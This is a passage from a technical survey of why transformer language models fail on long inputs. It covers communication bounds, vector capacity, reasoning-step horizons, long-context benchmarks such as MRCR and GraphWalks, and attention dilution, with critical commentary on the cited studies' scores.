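This argument gives a tight bound for majority. The message must grow in proportion to $\log n$ even if $n^{0.99}$ of the $n$ tokens get through, and $\log_2 n$ bits are enough without any selected tokens. Another result shows that it is easy to check whether some earlier number and the last number add up to a multiple of $m$, but hard to check this for two earlier numbers plus the last, because whether one earlier number works depends on the other.

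The three functions may perform any computation, so only the communication between them limits a BAPO. This makes the hardness results stronger, but it makes a BAPO-easy label less reliable evidence that a transformer can do the task. PARITY is BAPO-easy because it needs only one bit of communication, yet Hahn proved that, under his assumptions, a transformer's confidence on it must fall as the input gets longer. Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge that models can fail on BAPO-easy tasks.

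The categories also describe how the required information grows with input length, not how much a task needs at a given length. At 200 items, a majority count takes 8 bits. Tracking a machine with 1,000 possible states takes 10 bits, but this task counts as easy because the number of states doesn't grow with the input. The theory therefore explains a model's failure at 200 items only if the model's usable bandwidth is tiny. Schnabel and colleagues conjecture that it is, but say they don't know why.

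Their tests support the ranking of the tasks. They gave versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini 100 random instances of each problem at various lengths and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. Most models did consistently well on the easy tasks, though less so on the one with pairs of numbers. On the hard tasks, accuracy was low or fell rapidly as length increased, and at length 200 even the large models did no better than guessing. Models also did poorly on a form of link-following in which they had to trace two chains of variable assignments in a program to find whether the last variable had the value "a" or "b".

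We would expect such failures if the bandwidth were small, but also if the models had never learned to count or follow links in a single pass. Measuring how much a vector can hold helps to separate these explanations.

### How much text fits into one vector

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reports the original cramming tests, most of which used a single optimised vector for each text. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book using one vector. The limit was the same for fan fiction that appeared online after the model's release, which rules out memorised training text as the explanation. For words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, the limit was 792 tokens.

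Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about a text. The average reduction was 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 bits for random words, a difference of only 7%, although the limits in tokens differ by a factor of two.

The vector has to supply only the information the model can't predict. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, the vector must supply 3 bits, because $2^3=8$. At a probability of 1/64, it must supply 6 bits. A vector that can hold 4,800 bits therefore covers 1,600 tokens of the first kind but only 800 of the second. When a text contains more uncertainty than the vector can remove, the vector removes roughly the same number of bits whatever the text. The Pythia models are an exception, since their vectors removed more uncertainty from random words than from books.

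A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, and the measured gain is about 7% of that. The measurements also depend on the procedure. For Llama-3.2 1B, Kuratov and colleagues found that one vector let the model predict an average of 426 more tokens of book text correctly, about three times the 138 tokens per vector that Meyer and colleagues found. Kuratov and colleagues had the model predict each token from the true preceding text, whereas Meyer and colleagues required it to generate the whole passage without a mistake. The two groups' results are much closer for the smallest Pythia models, so the stricter requirement is probably not the whole explanation.

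A vector with room for thousands of bits can hold an 8-bit count, so vector size isn't what stops a model from finding the majority among 200 items. The optimiser that fitted thousands of bits into a vector knew the target text and spent many steps encoding it, while a model reading a prompt has to compute its own summary in a single pass. According to Kuratov and colleagues, trained systems for compressing text into vectors shorten it by at most about ten times without loss. Writing the right information into a vector therefore seems harder than storing it there or reading it out.

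### When longer inputs help

Finding a majority requires an exact count only when the margin is small. If 60% of a million marks are yes, a random sample of 100 gives the right answer about 97% of the time. If the margin is a single mark, every mark has to be counted. Questions about the overall composition of an input can become easier as the input grows, because an average over more items is a better estimate.

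Alokhina and Li (2025), in *From Small to Large*, prove a bound of this kind for geometric data such as graphs and point clouds, which are sets of points sampled from a shape. They treat the input as $n$ independent samples from a continuous object, and compare the transformer's output for the sample with its output for the whole object. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected difference is at most proportional to

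$$n^{-1/(D+2)}+n^{-\rho}$$

where $D$ is the dimension of the object and $\rho$ describes how quickly the positional information converges as the sample grows. For a surface, $D$ is 2, so the first term halves when $n$ increases 16-fold. Each point has less and less influence on the output, but here that is an advantage, because no single point should decide the answer.

The bound is numerically very loose. Its constants include a factor of $16^{K+1}$ for a transformer with $K$ layers, which is about $5\times10^{39}$ for 32 layers. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to text, because the words of a document aren't independent samples and reordering them can change the answer.

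### Written steps and external memory

A model can count by keeping a running total, and writing down intermediate results can also reduce how much information other tasks require at each step. To find the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father from two facts in a prompt, the model can look up the father's name, write it down, and then look up his birthday. It can follow a chain of links by writing down each item it reaches.

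Schnabel and colleagues prove that, for any problem a computer can decide and any maximum input length, a BAPO that writes intermediate tokens can solve the problem with only 2 bits and 3 attended tokens per step. The construction simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and writes out the machine's entire tape after each operation, so a calculation with 1,000 tape cells and a million operations would take about a billion tokens.

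The number of reasoning tokens also mattered in their tests. Asking ordinary models to reason in about 250 words modestly improved accuracy on the hard tasks, mainly for short inputs. The reasoning models o3 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash did extremely well with no limit on reasoning length, and sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens.

Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer following a long chain of facts must write at least $\frac{1}{100}\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$ steps. For a layer the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, this bound doesn't exceed one step until $n$ reaches about 650 million.

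Qiao and colleagues tested whether external memory adds anything to reasoning within a single response. They used 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one condition, the model received the whole expression and could reason in writing before answering. In the other, an external memory held the expression. The model chose the next operator in one call, and a simple program fetched that operator and the numbers on either side. The model then calculated the result in another call, and the program put it back into the expression. These steps repeated until only one number remained.

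At 30 operators, the loop was more accurate than a single request by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, it was sometimes no more accurate, or was less accurate. An expression with 30 operators requires about 60 calls, and one mistake can make the result wrong. If each call were independently correct 99.5% of the time, the loop would get 74% of these expressions right.

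For GLM4.5-air, Qiao and colleagues also counted errors by type across all lengths. The loop reduced mathematical errors from 341 to 126, but truncated or badly formatted outputs rose from 11 to 90. Overall accuracy increased from 72.9% to 83.4%.

These expressions are far shorter than a context window, so the sensitivity theorem doesn't explain why the single request failed. The gains from the loop are good evidence for dividing up the work, but the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of memory, because the loop also uses more calls, follows a fixed procedure and gives the model only two numbers to combine at a time. Asking the model to follow the same procedure within one response would be a useful control.

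Qiao and colleagues' theorem about agents, by contrast, covers inputs of any length. For every Turing machine, they construct an agent that gives the same output as the machine on every input for which the machine stops. The agent consists of two transformers, a memory and four simple tools, and each turn of its loop carries out one operation of the machine. The size and precision of the transformers depend on the machine's number of states and symbols but not on the length of the input, so only the memory has to grow. The tools are the same for every machine, so they can't contain the solution to a particular task.

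The transformer that decides whether to continue still reads the whole memory but only has to detect whether the machine has reached its final state. The other transformer computes the next operation. Neither has to compress the whole calculation into one vector. The proof uses hand-chosen weights and guarantees that every operation is correct, whereas a trained model makes occasional mistakes, as the arithmetic experiment showed.

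### The Deterministic Horizon

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that written reasoning has a limit of about 19 to 31 steps on tasks that require tracking a state exactly. In their main test, a model has to rearrange 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and an answer is correct if the model's swaps produce the target order. Across 12 models, accuracy fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 31. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% by written reasoning and 76% to 94% when they could use an exact solver.

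To explain this decline, Guo, Wu and Yiu assume that the chance of an error at step $i$ is $\epsilon_0+\gamma i/L_{\text{eff}}$, so that it rises steadily as the reasoning gets longer. It follows that

$$P(\text{no error in } m \text{ steps}) \le \exp\!\left(-m\epsilon_0-\frac{\gamma\,m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

This inequality is proved, but the error rate in it is an assumption, and its values come from fitting the accuracy curve. For GPT-4o, the fitted error rate starts at 2% and increases by 0.1 percentage points per step, so the formula crosses 50% at about 22 steps. Because of the fitting, the formula doesn't independently predict that depth.

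The success rate doesn't drop abruptly at the horizon either. A constant error rate of 3.1% per step would also give a 50% success rate at 22 steps, with 73% at 10 steps and 39% at 30. GPT-4o achieved 78% at 10 steps and 34% at 30. The rising error rate fits better, and Guo, Wu and Yiu report that the improvement is statistically significant, but most of the decline up to the horizon comes from a constant error accumulating over the steps. The horizon also depends on the chosen success rate. At 95%, the same formula gives a horizon of 2.4 steps.

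A separate theorem limits how many states a single attention layer can distinguish, assuming the vectors it averages are only weakly correlated. For an estimated GPT-4o architecture, the limit is about 18,425 bits, more than 400 times the 44.3 bits needed to specify the order of 16 items. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that this limit doesn't restrict the models they tested. They suggest that attention becomes less focused as the reasoning gets longer, but they don't prove a link between the theorem and the error rate. The loss of focus they measured would account for only about 11% of the fitted increase in errors.

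The link between the horizon and model size also comes from fitting data. In four open models, the horizon was close to 0.314 times the square root of the number of coordinates in a vector. Two of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and two have 70 or 72 billion, so the data cover little more than two sizes. A formula based on the number of parameters fits at least as well.

The evidence that training can't extend the horizon comes from one experiment. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 optimal solutions, and its accuracy on deep puzzles rose by only 0.9 percentage points. This result covers one model and one dataset, and it can't rule out other training methods. The puzzles also have a simple solution that needs no search, which is to repeatedly swap any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target. Some failures may therefore come from choosing a poor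 method rather than from losing track of the state.

Guo (2026), in a doctoral thesis also called *The Deterministic Horizon*, makes the much stronger claims that architecture alone sets the ceiling, that no amount of training can move it, and that it can be calculated from the number of layers and the width of the vectors. The theorems in the conference paper don't imply any of this, so the stronger version needs additional assumptions. Some of the paper's measurements also suggest that architecture isn't the only factor. The horizon was 31 for o3-mini and 29 for the larger o3, a difference Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute to o3-mini's reasoning strategies. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort and regard those horizons as lower bounds, so more effort might extend the horizons without any change in architecture.

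The study doesn't establish whether the range of 19 to 31 holds for current models. Its newest models include Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, but none of the flagships of late 2026. Results from other kinds of reasoning are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating. To show how hard discrete reasoning is for these models, Yuan and colleagues cite a top score of 29.2%, by GPT-5.2 Pro, on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version of the set. The new score doesn't refute the horizon, because these problems don't measure exact tracking over a given number of steps. But the old score was weak evidence of an architectural barrier.

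## Where models fail on long inputs in practice

A model's measured effective length depends partly on how researchers build the test. Most start with a task the model can do on a short input. They surround the evidence, the passage that contains the answer, with irrelevant text called filler. Then they add more filler without changing the question, repeat the test with the evidence in different places, and report the greatest length at which accuracy still reaches a pass mark.

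### How the pass mark changes the result

The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for two models on one task.

| Input tokens | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 96 | 91 | 84 | 71 | 48 |
| Model B | 62 | 62 | 61 | 60 | 58 | 55 |

Model A has an effective length of 4,000 tokens at a pass mark of 95%, 64,000 at 80%, and 256,000 at 50%. Model B never reaches 80%, but at a pass mark of 50% its effective length is a million tokens, about four times model A's.

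Researchers can also set the mark relative to each model's score on short inputs. If the mark is 85% of that score, model A needs 83.3% and again passes at up to 64,000 tokens. Model B needs only 52.7%, so it passes at a million tokens even though it gets 45% of the answers wrong. A relative mark shows how much of its accuracy a model keeps as the input grows, but an absolute mark is more useful to someone who needs reliable answers.

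Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as inputs get longer. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports accuracy at 2K, 4K, 8K and 16K tokens. It generally fell with length, but two Qwen3 models dipped at 4K and partly recovered at 8K. If the pass mark were between one of these models' scores at 4K and 8K, the model would fail at the shorter length and pass at the longer one. Sampling error also makes results near the pass mark uncertain. On 50 questions, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

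### Position, units and filler

The position of the evidence can matter as much as the length of the input. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes tests of three models on BABILong, which hides simple facts in long texts. One of them, Jev, is a decision model, meaning it chooses from a limited set of outputs. All three were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the input, where Jev scored 80.4%. This drop is not visible in an average over all positions or in a test that puts the evidence only at the end.

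The reported length of an input depends on the unit. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) measures its inputs in characters, from 10,000 to 1 million, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) measure length with the Llama 3 tokeniser, and note that 512K of its tokens often become more than 600K in commercial models.

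A test of how length affects a model has to keep the question the same as the input grows. Padding does this, though artificially. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) instead combines 500 short passages from one reading-comprehension dataset, averaging 1K tokens, with 500 long texts from another, averaging 95K. It presents these natural lengths as stronger causal evidence than padding, since padding may itself disturb the model. But the long texts also come with different questions, so a lower score on them may reflect harder questions rather than length.

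### What the main tests ask for

The oldest of the common tests is the needle in a haystack, which Gregory Kamradt introduced in 2023. One sentence is placed in a long document, and the model has to retrieve the fact it contains. RULER, a 2024 benchmark, added tests with several needles and with decoys, along with other artificial tasks. These tests show whether a single item can affect the answer from a given position, which is the ability the dilution bounds concern. They are also lenient because, as *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out, the needle is unrelated to the text around it and is therefore easier to find.

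In many such tests the question also repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the right place by matching words. NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes this overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make that connection while searching.

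The difference is large in small models. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 86.4% of RULER's document questions at 4K tokens and 71.4% at 64K. On NoLiMa it scored 36.7% at 4K and 17.2% at 32K. With a pass mark of 70%, its effective length is at least 64K on the RULER questions, but it fails NoLiMa at the shortest length tested. The low NoLiMa score at 4K suggests that the model often can't make the connection even in a fairly short text, so only the further fall to 17.2% is an effect of length.

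*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* also requires the model to cite the needle, which shows whether it found the evidence separately from whether it used it. In one variant, a second needle states the connecting fact. In another, the second needle contradicts common knowledge, so a model that answers from memory gets the question wrong.

MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about a particular animal. The model has to reproduce one specified answer, for example the sixth poem. In the version with eight of these poems, or "needles", a model that finds them but ignores their order picks the right one an eighth of the time.

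GraphWalks lists links between nodes in a graph. Some questions ask which nodes link to a given node, which only requires retrieving several items. Others require a breadth-first search, in which the model starts at one node and follows links outward one step at a time. This is the link-following task for which no fixed amount of information is enough.

Yen and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on the same open models. The table shows the percentage scores of the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B. The retrieval score averages four tasks from RULER and a similar benchmark, and this version of MRCR has four needles.

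| Test | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| MRCR | 91.1 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| GraphWalks | 75.1 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 42.7 |

At a pass mark of 70%, the same model has an effective length of at least 128K on retrieval, 32K on MRCR and 64K on GraphWalks.

Some scores in the same dataset probably don't measure how well a model uses long inputs. Four Qwen3 models each scored 0% on retrieval at 128K and 29.0% on GraphWalks. Yen and colleagues warn that at this length the input and output together can exceed a model's native context window. The four models probably gave no usable answer, and the grading probably gives credit for an empty answer when no node fits the question. If so, Gemma's 42.7% is only about 14 points above the score for giving no answer. Qwen3.5-35B scored 0% on MRCR at every length, even at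 8K, where it scored 98.2% on retrieval. OpenAI's public version of MRCR gives no credit unless the answer begins with a code stated in the prompt, so the model may have used the wrong format.

Tests on real documents and tasks are closer to ordinary use, but they make it harder to isolate the cause of a failure. *One Thousand and One Pairs* uses pairs of nearly identical claims about a novel, written by people who had read it, so a model may need to draw on several parts of the book. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents at 32K and 128K tokens. The median drop in accuracy was 10.4 points, and one model's accuracy didn't drop. GLM 4.5 Air invented answers about things that weren't in the documents 3.4% of the time at 32K and 12.4% at 128K. The study used each model's best temperature and hardware at each length, so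 a model's settings could differ between 32K and 128K.

*LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that gather information with tools, as the descriptions of their environments get longer. At 8K tokens, most models solved more than 70% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 96%, but average accuracy fell quickly as the descriptions grew. In the longer settings, the leading commercial models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones. Models that retrieved more text through their tools tended to do better, so some failures may come from reading too little rather than from losing track of what was read.

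### MRCR scores of frontier models

Developers' own MRCR results are the easiest scores to find for inputs near a million tokens. The table gives MRCR v2 scores in percent.

| Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 (512K–1M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 (512K–1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 (256K) | 32.2 (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 (256K) | 78.3 (1M) |
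| Gemini 3 Pro | — | 26.3 (1M) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | — | 18.5 (1M) |

The GPT scores come from OpenAI, which used eight needles, reports the best result at any level of reasoning effort, and leaves the columns for competitors' models blank. The Opus scores, also for eight needles, come from allthings.how, which cites Anthropic's system card. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* gives the Sonnet score and a slightly lower figure for Opus 4.6, 76%. R&D World takes the Gemini score from Google's evaluation card of November 2025. It also notes that Anthropic's 76% had not yet been independently verified and that versions of MRCR differ in difficulty.

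The scores therefore don't support a detailed ranking of the companies. Comparisons between models from the same company are more informative. With a pass mark of 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol passes only in the shorter range, while GPT-6 Astra passes in both. Opus 4.7 did much worse than Opus 4.6 at both lengths, although it was newer and scored higher on several programming tests. Knowing that its context window was a million tokens would not have helped predict this drop.

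Anthropic's later system cards make it hard to tell whether its models recovered. An earlier card has sections on MRCR v2 and GraphWalks under long context. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has only GraphWalks under that heading, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has only ProgramBench, a programming benchmark.

On LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* leaderboard, which tests breadth-first search on inputs above 128K tokens, Claude Mythos Preview ranks first at 80.0%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and GPT-5.5 at 45.4%. Opus 4.6 therefore did comparatively well on two rather different tests, although this leaderboard covers only seven models.

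### Independent tests of frontier models

Yen and colleagues tested five commercial models from 2026 on inputs of up to 512K tokens, using 50 examples per dataset and medium reasoning effort where the model offered a choice. At 512K, the models scored close to the maximum on retrieval. The researchers then tested two abilities that retrieval tests don't measure.

State tracking means working out the result of a long series of changes. In one task, a model reads about balls under cups on 100 tables and has to say where the three balls on one table end up after many swaps. Other tasks involve coins moving between piles, orders in a market, and edits to code. Pattern learning means predicting something, such as a chess player's next move, from many earlier examples. A longer input should make this easier because it gives the model more examples.

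The table shows average scores on the six datasets of each kind, in standard deviations above or below the mean across all models and lengths. The baseline is a simple guess that barely uses the input.

| Model | State tracking, 8K | State tracking, 128K | Pattern learning, 8K | Pattern learning, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
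| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Baseline | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

All five models got worse at state tracking as inputs grew longer. They scored almost the same at 8K, but at 128K GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above Gemini 3.5 Flash. The declines were smaller on pattern learning, where GPT-5.6 Terra improved. At 512K, the commercial models often did no better than the baseline on the cups, coins and market tasks.

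These results depend partly on the rules of the test. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve state tracking by writing code, though an ordinary program could follow the cups without error. The open reasoning models had a limit of 16K tokens for reasoning, and many reached it. One Qwen model reached it at number 817 in a written list of swaps.

That list was probably much longer than necessary. If each swap takes 12 tokens, a 128K input contains about 10,700 swaps, but only about 107 concern the table in the question. A model that wrote down only those would stay well within its budget. Yen and colleagues also found that a budget of 32K was no better than one of 16K. The failure therefore seems to come partly from the choice of method, as it may have in the sorting puzzles of *The Deterministic Horizon*.

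### Adding length to a fixed problem

In most of these tests, a longer input also gives the model more to search or more steps to follow. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such differences one by one. They split each problem into evidence and a question, put the evidence first and the question last, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them.

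The study used four tasks that models do fairly well on when the input is short. One gave the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. The others came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and HumanEval (programming). The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a context window of 128K tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a window of 32K tokens.

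To check whether the models could still find the evidence, Du and colleagues asked them to recite it in a separate request. A recitation counted only if it matched the evidence and the question exactly. With essays as filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on the problems dropped by 24.2 points. On the sums, accuracy fell by 59 points from 96% within about 7,000 tokens, while the recitation score fell by 8 points.

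Essays might distract a model, so the next experiment padded the input with spaces instead. Llama's score on the sums still fell by 48 points at 30,000 tokens. In one example, the problem says that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model restated these facts correctly and worked out that x2 is 100. It then wrote that x2 was unknown and stopped without an answer.

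Finally, Du and colleagues masked the filler, so the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. The table shows Llama's accuracy in percent, calculated from the published drops.

| Masked tokens | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0 | 86.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 66.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 51.5 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 41.7 |
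| HumanEval | 57.3 | 51.8 | 35.3 | 40.8 | 7.3 |

This is the most informative of the three experiments because dilution can't explain the decline. Masked tokens get no attention weight, so the model divides its attention among the same tokens as in the short prompt. The only difference is the distance between the evidence and the question.

Another version put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence was directly next to the question. Accuracy at 30,000 tokens fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Both models use rotary encoding, which depends only on distances between tokens, and the distance between evidence and question doesn't change here. The spaces must therefore have lowered accuracy either by taking some of the attention or by moving the evidence and question further from the opening tokens. "Context length alone" covers at least two changes, greater distance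 in the masked test and additional visible tokens in this one.

The experiments also don't justify a claim as strong as "perfect retrieval", because a model that can recite the evidence when asked may still fail to use all of it when solving the problem. Du and colleagues propose a remedy that would help whether or not this happens. The model first recites the evidence, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. This raised Mistral's GSM8K score at 26,250 tokens from 35.5% to 66.7%. The score without filler also rose, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a small part of the gain is unrelated to length.

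The results for commercial models are weaker and less consistent. With up to 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its answers were probably missing or unreadable. The Claude model's published results for the sums and for HumanEval are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation test on commercial models. All five models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025. The study is good evidence that added length can worsen some models' performance at a small fraction of their context window, but not that it must do so for every transformer.

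### Proven thresholds beside measured lengths

The next table lists these results beside thresholds from earlier sections. One of its two right-hand columns gives a proven limit, and the other gives particular models' results.

| Subject | Threshold from a theorem | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Text stored in one optimised vector | 2,230 tokens for Pythia-1B | About 261 tokens of book text for Pythia-1B, at 50% success |
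| Output from prompts of any length | About $10^{2972}$ tokens for Gemma-3 270M | Small models trained to copy up to 50 tokens fail within their context windows |
| Influence of one token in one layer | 220,000 tokens with a spread of 10; 4.85 billion with a spread of 20 | Retrieval: Llama-3.1-8B scores 97.3% at 64K and 72.5% at 128K |
| Influence of one token in 32 layers | About $10^{68}$ tokens with $C=1$ | MRCR: Opus 4.7 scores 32.2% at 1M; GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% at 512K–1M |
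| One more copy of a repeated token | 2.1 million tokens for 32 layers, 16-bit numbers and no positional encoding | Gemma 7B's last vectors almost coincide at about 50 digits |
| Finding a majority in one pass | No fixed length; 20 bits are enough for a million items | Large models do no better than guessing at 200 items |

The theorem and the test concern the same quantity in the same model only in the first row, where they differ by a factor of about 8.5. The third row's threshold of 220,000 tokens is for a hypothetical layer with a spread of 10. Nobody derived it from the attention scores of Llama, which has 32 layers, so it can't be compared directly with the somewhat shorter length at which Llama's retrieval declines, even though the two look close.

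The measurements in the fourth row differ greatly, but the threshold is too high to distinguish them. The theorem allows both models to succeed, so it can't explain why only one did. The last row has no threshold, yet it has one of the shortest measured lengths.

### Failures that later models removed

If two models have the same architecture and only one fails at a given length, the architecture didn't make that failure unavoidable. Open models are better suited to this comparison because commercial developers rarely publish enough detail to make it. For example, the rise in MRCR score from 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5 to 76% or more for Opus 4.6 could reflect changes in both architecture and training.

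ProLong-8B, which its developers made by training Llama 3 8B further on long texts, has the same number of layers and the same vector size as Llama 3.1 8B. In tests by Yen and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.0% on retrieval at 128K tokens, and the base version of ProLong scored 95.1%. Qwen3-30B scored 63.1% at 64K, while a later instruction-tuned release of the same size scored 98.2% at 64K and 98.5% at 128K. Developers often adjust the rotary encoding when they extend a context window, so training may not account for all of the improvement. But the dilution bounds cover rotary encodings with any base and apply to both models in each pair.

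Gemini 1.5 had trouble with repetitive strings in 2024, and the problem has only partly gone away. The 2026 models that Guo and colleagues tested still sometimes failed to copy long runs of a single letter.

State tracking has improved less than retrieval. At 128K tokens, ProLong's base model scored −0.43 on the state-tracking scale and Llama 3.1 8B's scored −0.45, both slightly below the baseline of −0.40. The further training that nearly doubled the retrieval score at this length left the model no better at following a series of changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.28 on the same tasks, so language models can do much better, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to tell how much of the difference comes from training.

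## Causes of failure at lengths the bounds allow

A bound that allows success at 100,000 tokens doesn't show that a particular model's weights achieve it. The model's training examples are mostly short, and in a long input it has to pick out the relevant tokens among many others. Either factor can cause failure by itself, so an experiment can identify the cause only if it changes one and holds the other fixed.

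### Competition for attention

Suppose that the relevant token's attention score exceeds all the others by $g$. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n-1}$$

For an advantage of 10, $e^{g}$ is about 22,000, so the token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, half among about 22,000, 18% among 100,000 and about 2% among a million. It needs an advantage of 13.8 to keep half the weight among a million tokens. Training on short prompts does little to produce an advantage that large, because an advantage of 10 already gives the token 85% of the weight among 4,000 tokens.

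A weight of 2% on the relevant token can still be enough. The head's output is that token's vector times 0.02, plus the weighted sum of all the other vectors. If those vectors are independent and average to zero, they largely cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number. At a million tokens, the relevant token's contribution is about 22 times the typical size of the others' combined contribution, and it stays larger up to about 485 million tokens. If the other vectors are all alike, as in a long run of one letter, they don't cancel, and the model has to detect a 2% change in a nearly constant average.

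The formula also assumes that all the irrelevant tokens have the same score. If their scores instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the few high scores add far more weight than the low ones remove. A token that scores 10 above the average then falls to half the weight at about 3,000 tokens instead of 22,000. A longer text also contains more irrelevant tokens that score nearly as high as the relevant one by chance. Among a million irrelevant tokens, the highest will score about 9.7 above the average.

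Du and colleagues tested this cause by masking the inserted spaces so that the model couldn't attend to them. With 30,000 spaces, Llama-3.1-8B lost 48 points on the sums when it could attend to the spaces and 50 when it couldn't. Competition from the spaces therefore can't account for that failure, though it may matter more in other models or with other kinds of filler.

### Attention on typical inputs

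The dilution bounds hold for every prompt. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead analyzes when attention stays selective on random prompts as the context grows. In its model, a token's score depends on how closely its key vector aligns with a fixed query vector. The keys are $n$ random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and a factor $\beta$ multiplies all the scores.

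If $\beta$ stays fixed or grows too slowly with $n$, every individual weight goes to zero. If it grows too fast, the closest key gets all the weight. At a critical rate between these extremes, a few of the closest keys keep substantial shares. Strong scaling can therefore help a head retrieve one item but make the head useless for a majority count, which requires averaging over many items.

For keys spread evenly over the sphere, the critical $\beta$ grows in proportion to $n^{2/(d-1)}$. Earlier analyses of simpler models found growth proportional to $\ln n$ or $\sqrt{\ln n}$. When the input grows from 1,000 tokens to a million, the critical $\beta$ doubles under the $\ln n$ rule and rises by 41% under the $\sqrt{\ln n}$ rule. Under the $n^{2/(d-1)}$ rule, it grows by a factor of 32 in five dimensions but by only 11% in 128 dimensions, the size of a Llama-3.1-8B head.

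The last figure is not a usable recommendation because the formula describes a context so crowded that some random key almost coincides with the query. In 128 dimensions, a context would need around $10^{47}$ evenly spread keys before any of them could be expected to have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the query. The keys in a trained model may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, which the theory also covers. Bruno and colleagues attribute the different rates to the geometry of the competing scores. Choosing a scaling rule for a particular head therefore requires measuring its scores.

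*Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2026) studies how many tokens a head must read before its output is close to what it would be with infinitely many tokens. The analysis assumes fixed weights and tokens drawn independently from one distribution. The speed of convergence depends on the largest score that two tokens can give each other when their size is limited to the typical spread of the data. The paper calls this the attention horizon, $H$. It is a score, whereas an information horizon is a length or an amount of input.

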